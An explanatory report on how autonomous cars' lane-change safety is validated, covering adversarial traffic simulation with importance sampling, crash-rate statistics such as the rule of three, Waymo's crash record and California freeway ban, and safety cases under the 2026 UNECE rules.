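This study tests how a car responds when another driver changes lanes. Testing a model that makes its own lane changes would require randomizing the behavior of the driver behind it, including how soon that driver notices and how hard they brake. The three measurements from each recorded lane change do not include that driver's reaction time or braking.

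### Traffic that creates dangerous situations

A cut-in described by three numbers is simple enough for this method, but motorway traffic involves many vehicles that each make a decision every second. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all the altered decisions, so it can vary greatly. The tester generally needs more runs when the average squared weight is higher. If a tester altered 100 independent decisions and each weight had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average squared weight of the drive would be 1.09¹⁰⁰, or about 5,500. For five decisions, it would be about 1.5.

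Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solve this by altering very few decisions. Their simulated traffic normally copies the frequencies of manoeuvres in recorded driving from Michigan. Each second, the program does the following:

1. For every nearby vehicle, it considers 33 possible actions: changing lanes to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking.
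2. It multiplies the natural probability of each action by the estimated probability that the action would lead to a crash with the car under test. The result is the action's "criticality".
3. If any vehicle has a criticality above a threshold, it selects the one with the highest total.
4. With probability ε, that vehicle acts as it would in normal traffic. Otherwise, the program chooses among its actions in proportion to their criticality.

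Suppose a cut-in is the only dangerous action available to a vehicle and has a natural probability of 0.1%. With ε = 0.5, the vehicle cuts in about half the time, and each cut-in has a weight of 0.002. Any other action has a weight of 2. Because the program keeps some natural behaviour, no single decision can have a weight above 1/ε.

The program altered only 1.5 to 1.7% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars over stretches of 400 metres, aiming for a 30% margin of error. For a rule-based car, they needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. For a car trained by reinforcement learning, they needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. When they repeated the second experiment with different values of ε, they needed an average of between 2,270 and 9,400 tests, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

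To estimate which actions are dangerous, the program needs a model of the car under test. Feng and colleagues used simple rules for following other cars and changing lanes as a stand-in. A learned planner with unusual weaknesses may crash in situations where the stand-in would not, and nothing would lead the program to create those situations more often.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced part of this procedure with a neural network that sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes its dangerous move. The network is hard to train because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. In one experiment, Feng, Sun and colleagues removed the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was close and joined the rest together. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained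 on all the data learned nothing useful.

On a two-lane motorway, the method needed an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. As a check, the team also ran 234 million ordinary tests, and the car crashed in about one of every 6.3 million. In the altered traffic it crashed in about one of every 310 tests, and applying the weights brought the estimate back to the ordinary rate.

The researchers then drove a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached a 30% margin after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one, while ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each. The researchers could not run enough ordinary tests on the tracks to check the result.

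### Dangers missing from the traffic model

Importance sampling can make a rare behaviour more common in a test only if the traffic model includes that behaviour. Suppose a model leaves out drivers looking at their phones, and a test using it finds one crash in ten million lane changes. If real drivers are looking at a phone during one lane change in 10,000, and one in 100 of those distracted drivers hits the ego vehicle, the true crash rate is at least one in a million, ten times the estimate. The test's margin of error would not account for this difference, because it covers only chance variation within the model.

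The simulated traffic in both studies by Feng and colleagues leaves out or distorts some real driving. The 2021 traffic is based on driving at 20 to 40 m/s on dry roads in daylight. In both studies, background vehicles never brake harder than 4 m/s², so a car ahead cannot make an emergency stop. Lane changes take one second instead of several, which makes cut-ins more abrupt than real ones. These errors might partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much from the simulation alone.

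A model can also look worse when background vehicles lack a behaviour that real drivers have. In Model B's dangerous lane changes, the driver behind must brake at 5 m/s² after half a second to avoid a collision. Many real drivers could brake that hard, but a background vehicle limited to 4 m/s² would crash.

In the 2021 study, the team compared speeds and gaps from about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving with those in the recordings and found a close match. This is a useful check on everyday traffic. But the rule-based car crashed only about once every 800,000 kilometres, so behaviour that matters for crashes could be badly wrong without affecting the match.

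The choice of distribution for rare events has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that two distributions fitted the inverse of TTC almost equally well, and chose the exponential one because it was simpler. Most of the data lie far from a crash, so a distribution can fit well overall and still misestimate how common the most dangerous cases are. If the inverse of TTC averages 0.1 per second and follows an exponential distribution, it exceeds 1 per second (a TTC under one second) in about one case in 22,000. With a Pareto distribution that has the same average and a moderately heavy tail, this could happen in one case in 525, about 40 times as often.

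Huang and colleagues note that traditional lane-change models have difficulty with sudden changes in how much risk a driver will accept, and their survey leaves out distracted driving. The 2025 and 2026 traffic networks described earlier may capture more of this variety, but they also cause crashes that real drivers would avoid. The best rate in ReactSim-Bench was 0.14 collisions per scenario. If a similar conflict occurred every 1,000 miles, that rate would add a false crash about every 7,000 miles and hide a true rate of one crash per 500,000 miles.

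A new driving model can also provoke behaviour from other drivers that nobody has recorded. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a simulator that correctly predicts one model's crash rate. A second model, once in 100 million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, so it could still get the second model's crash rate wrong. A car that hesitates halfway across a lane line might confuse drivers in this way, and recordings of ordinary drivers would contain few examples of how others respond.

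### When a few runs carry most of the weight

Even with a perfect traffic model, the estimate can be wrong if the test concentrates on the wrong dangers. In the earlier example, the driving model crashed only in dangerous cut-ins. Suppose it also crashes in one in 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because of an error in detecting lorries. The true crash rate then doubles to about two in 100,000.

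A test of 1,000 runs includes about 500 ordinary cut-ins, so it has a 0.5% chance of producing one of these crashes. In the other 99.5% of tests, the estimate stays near one in 100,000 with a narrow margin of error. If the crash occurs, its weight is about 2, compared with 0.0002 for each of the other crashes, so it raises the estimate about 200-fold, to one in 500. The estimates would average to the correct value over many tests, but almost every individual estimate would be misleading.

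Testers can detect the second case by calculating an effective number of crashes, which is the square of the sum of the crash weights divided by the sum of their squares. Fifty crashes of equal weight count as 50. With the extra crash of weight 2, the 51 crashes count as about one, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one run. The calculation does not detect the problem if the heavily weighted crash has not occurred.

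Training can cause the same problem. When Feng and colleagues trained their network on traffic it had generated itself, the finished test underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes had become much more frequent. The network had probably learned to produce some kinds of crash very often and others hardly ever, so its later training data contained few of the rarer kinds. The researchers avoided this by generating the training data with a fixed program that kept producing a variety of crashes.

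Very short tests are the most likely to miss types of crash that the network has not made more common. In 156 runs on a track, such a crash would almost certainly not appear. Testers can reserve some runs for ordinary traffic and try several stand-ins for the car under test, so that the search does not depend on one guess about the car's weaknesses. Both precautions make the test longer.

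## Road data and the safety case

On public roads, the sensors, the car and the other drivers are all real, so the results don't depend on a traffic model the way simulated crash rates do. But serious crashes are rare, and a car can drive millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### What an uneventful record shows

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a fatal accident. A short calculation gives the highest death rate that is still plausible:

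1. Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small.
2. For 95% confidence, find the value of p at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so that e^(−np) = 0.05.
3. Then np = −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to lane changes as well as miles. To show that a model crashes in fewer than one in 150,000 lane changes, a tester would need 450,000 lane changes without a crash. At the lane-change rate in highD, that is about 18,000 hours of motorway driving.

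*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied an exact version of the rule to American crash rates. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

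Real fleets have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its crash rate, or to show that its rate is lower than human drivers'.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
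| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row's mileage is so high because the assumed improvement is small. After about 580 million miles, a fleet that really had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of demonstrating that it was safer.

These calculations ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, one researcher argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose they believe that a car's death rate is either 0.5 or 5 per 100 million miles, and it then drives 50 million miles without a death. Engineers who were 90% confident in the lower rate beforehand should now be about 99% confident,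 and those who were 50% confident should be about 90% confident. The rule of three alone would only put an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles on the rate. The researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, because the result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from other tests.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By its own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

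The injury rate corresponds to about 180 crashes, so chance alone would typically shift it by no more than 15% in either direction, far too little to explain an 82% difference. But even if nobody had died in those crashes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

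Finding a fair human benchmark is more difficult. Waymo starts with police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding those on freeways, and makes three main adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does three fifths of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5.6, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a crash rate 75% above the city average. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there.

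Waymo also adjusts for differences in crash reporting. It has to report even minor contact to NHTSA, but people do not report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The third adjustment is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts only its own cars' miles, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. American police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the number of human crashes per mile instead would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to that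 of human drivers.

Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. This makes it the right benchmark for estimating how replacing today's drivers would change the number of crashes, but a lower standard than an attentive, sober driver.

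### What outside researchers found

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, avoided the reporting problem differently. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that they read reports of 736 public-road crashes involving automated vehicles and judged which were serious enough for a police report. About 22% were, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

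Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of such crashes from 2021 to 2024 was 68% below the human rate in four cities combined. In Austin, however, it was higher. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different years and the IIHS count includes crashes without injuries. The IIHS study supports Waymo's main conclusion but suggests that the size of the benefit depends on the city and the kind of crash.

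Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts have pointed to Waymo's use of pre-mapped urban roads, which limits how far the result applies elsewhere. The figures also leave out harm that involves no crash. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must report.

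### A whole system and its lane changes

Waymo's 82% reflects the whole service, including the sensors, maps, prediction, planning, braking, choice of roads, and the remote staff whom a car can ask for information in unusual situations. A system could have a good record despite a poor lane-change model if another program blocked the model's worst choices, or a bad record despite a good model.

Waymo's breakdown by crash type gives more direct evidence about lane-change decisions. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 68 "lateral" injury crashes, in which vehicles collide sideways. Waymo had 12, or 82% fewer. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 69% and 91%.

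Even this figure does not measure the quality of lane-change decisions. It includes crashes in which the other driver changed lanes, and it may omit some crashes that a bad lane change caused. When Model B, the earlier example, merges dangerously, the car behind hits the back of the ego vehicle, so an analyst might classify the crash as front-to-rear. Waymo's reduction in that category was only 48%, from 169 injury crashes to 88. To judge the decisions, a researcher would also need to know how many lane changes the cars made and how hard the drivers behind had to brake.

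### The freeway restriction in California

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers carrying passengers and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

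Waymo then stopped all its US freeway driving. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was its second such halt in California that year.

The benchmark covers only surface streets, so the restriction does not contradict the 82% figure. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its crash record therefore provides almost no evidence about lane changes at motorway speed, the example used throughout this report.

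But including freeways might not have revealed the problem either. Suppose a car meets a closure every 1,000 miles, enters one in 100 of them, and injures someone in one of every 100 closures it enters. That adds 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. A rate of 0.67 would rise to 0.77, which is still 80% below the human benchmark. The average would look almost the same even though road workers faced a serious new danger. Entering a closure without hitting anything would not affect the crash rate.

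A regulator need not wait for injuries before acting on failures such as driving into a closed lane, because a few incidents are enough to show that a car does not reliably recognise lane closures. A single incident can disprove a claim such as "the car stays out of closed lanes", whereas estimating a crash rate requires many events.

### New software and old miles

A crash rate describes the cars that drove the miles, but the software on those cars changes over time. Waymo combines its driverless miles across all software versions. It argues that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers routinely combine data from several versions, and even several manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Splitting the miles by version would also leave too few for each version to allow a precise comparison.

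Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every five weeks, so each version drives 25 million miles. If no one dies, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the American average. At Waymo's overall rate, each version would have about 17 injury crashes. An update that doubled the risk would probably be noticeable within the five weeks. An update that raised it by a fifth would add only three or four crashes, which could easily be chance.

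Discarding all the miles driven before each update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged. But the size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. A car with a retrained lane-change model that accepts slightly smaller gaps may behave as before for thousands of miles and then pull out in front of a fast car. The earlier miles are still evidence about the brakes and sensors, but not about how the new model chooses gaps.

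Developers can still get some use from miles driven with older software by rerunning difficult recorded events in simulation with the new version. This checks for known problems, within the limits of the simulator, but the new version may get into situations that the old one never did. Waymo says it evaluates every new version before release and relies on a safety case, rather than its crash comparison, to decide whether a version is safe enough.

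### How a safety case uses different tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides an overall claim into smaller claims that engineers can test. For a lane-change function, the overall claim might be that the car changes lanes on certain motorways, in dry weather, without unreasonable risk. The table shows how different kinds of evidence could support parts of this claim.

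| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model predicts other drivers' lane changes as accurately on these motorways as on those in the training data | Offline evaluation on recordings from these motorways |
| The car does not pull out where the driver behind could not stop in time | Simulation over a range of speeds, gaps and reaction times |
| The real car detects fast vehicles behind it, and steers and brakes as the simulated car does | Track tests |
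| The gaps, speeds and reactions in the simulation match those on these motorways | Supervised driving on the road |
| The crash rate in use is no higher than the developers predicted | Monitoring after release |

Offline accuracy is legitimate evidence here because the claim it supports is about prediction. It would be misleading only as evidence for the second claim.

The reasons for dividing tests between track and road are similar to those in IRT SystemX (2020), which set out French views on validation. Track tests suit manoeuvres too dangerous to repeat in public, and also help to check a simulation. Road tests suit ordinary situations, interactions with other people, and checks that the car operates only in the conditions it was designed for.

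Some evidence in a safety case applies only to a particular place. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, says that a review of hazards along a route applies only to that route, and that much of the full-system testing should take place there. A company moving a robotaxi service to a new city therefore cannot reuse all of its existing safety case.

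The claims also depend on one another. Suppose the simulated car is allowed to merge 25 metres in front of a vehicle closing at 10 m/s because the simulated driver behind reacts in one second. That driver would have to brake at 3.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. If road data show that many drivers take two seconds, only 5 metres remain when they start to brake, and they would need 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake. The unchanged simulation results would then no longer support the claim that the merge is safe.

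A safety case makes such dependencies visible, which a single score cannot do, but it may not cover every danger. If the developers left closed lanes off their list of hazards, every claim in the argument could be true and the car could still drive into a construction zone. The developers also write the argument and have an interest in its conclusion, so its value depends partly on how hard an outside assessor looks for gaps.

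### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted international rules that require a safety case for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties.

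One is UN Regulation 185 (adopted text in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A UN regulation of this type takes effect in every treaty member that has not objected or opted out (United Nations, 2026). *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives January 2027 as the starting date. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation. The United States belongs to the treaty behind this one. Each member is expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law but can decline if it gives its reasons (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

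The rules have four main parts:

- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to the end of the vehicle's use. Auditors check it.
- It must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence.
- It must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible.
- It must monitor the system after release and report safety problems.

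This differs from the approach of UN Regulation 157, which specifies how quickly a careful driver reacts and brakes. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. According to an earlier European Union regulation on EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that manufacturers need to supplement tests with documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

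The new rules accept simulation as evidence alongside track and road tests. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, proposed two weeks before the vote and listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and identify its limitations. For a lane-change model, one limitation might be that the simulated drivers brake instantly. A manufacturer that documented this limitation would have difficulty using the same simulator to show that close merges are safe.

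Assessors can run their own tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) allows them to do this in simulation if the tools are capable of the test. Someone still has to decide whether the simulator is accurate enough for the claim being checked.

The required level of safety also involves judgement. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they define and apply it, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. One company could compare its system with a model of an attentive driver, while another could use crash statistics that include drunk drivers. If the assessor accepted both, the two cars would have met different standards.

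Coverage, or how much of the driving task the tests include, is also unsettled. The draft guidance suggests assessing it by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and says none of these is sufficient alone. It also accepts that an automated car will sometimes make others adjust their speed, for example when it joins from a slip road. A manufacturer would still have to argue how much braking it is reasonable to impose on the driver behind. The motorway study near Xi'an by itself produced two limits, one about twice the other.

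This flexibility is useful because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and developers could tune their models to pass it. However, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Shared guidance should reduce these differences, but UN experts were still revising it for a meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but described them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

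Monitoring after release also requires judgement. One proposal for the guidance would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. Both matter when vehicles repeatedly enter construction zones, because few entries may cause a crash, but a crash there could kill a road worker.
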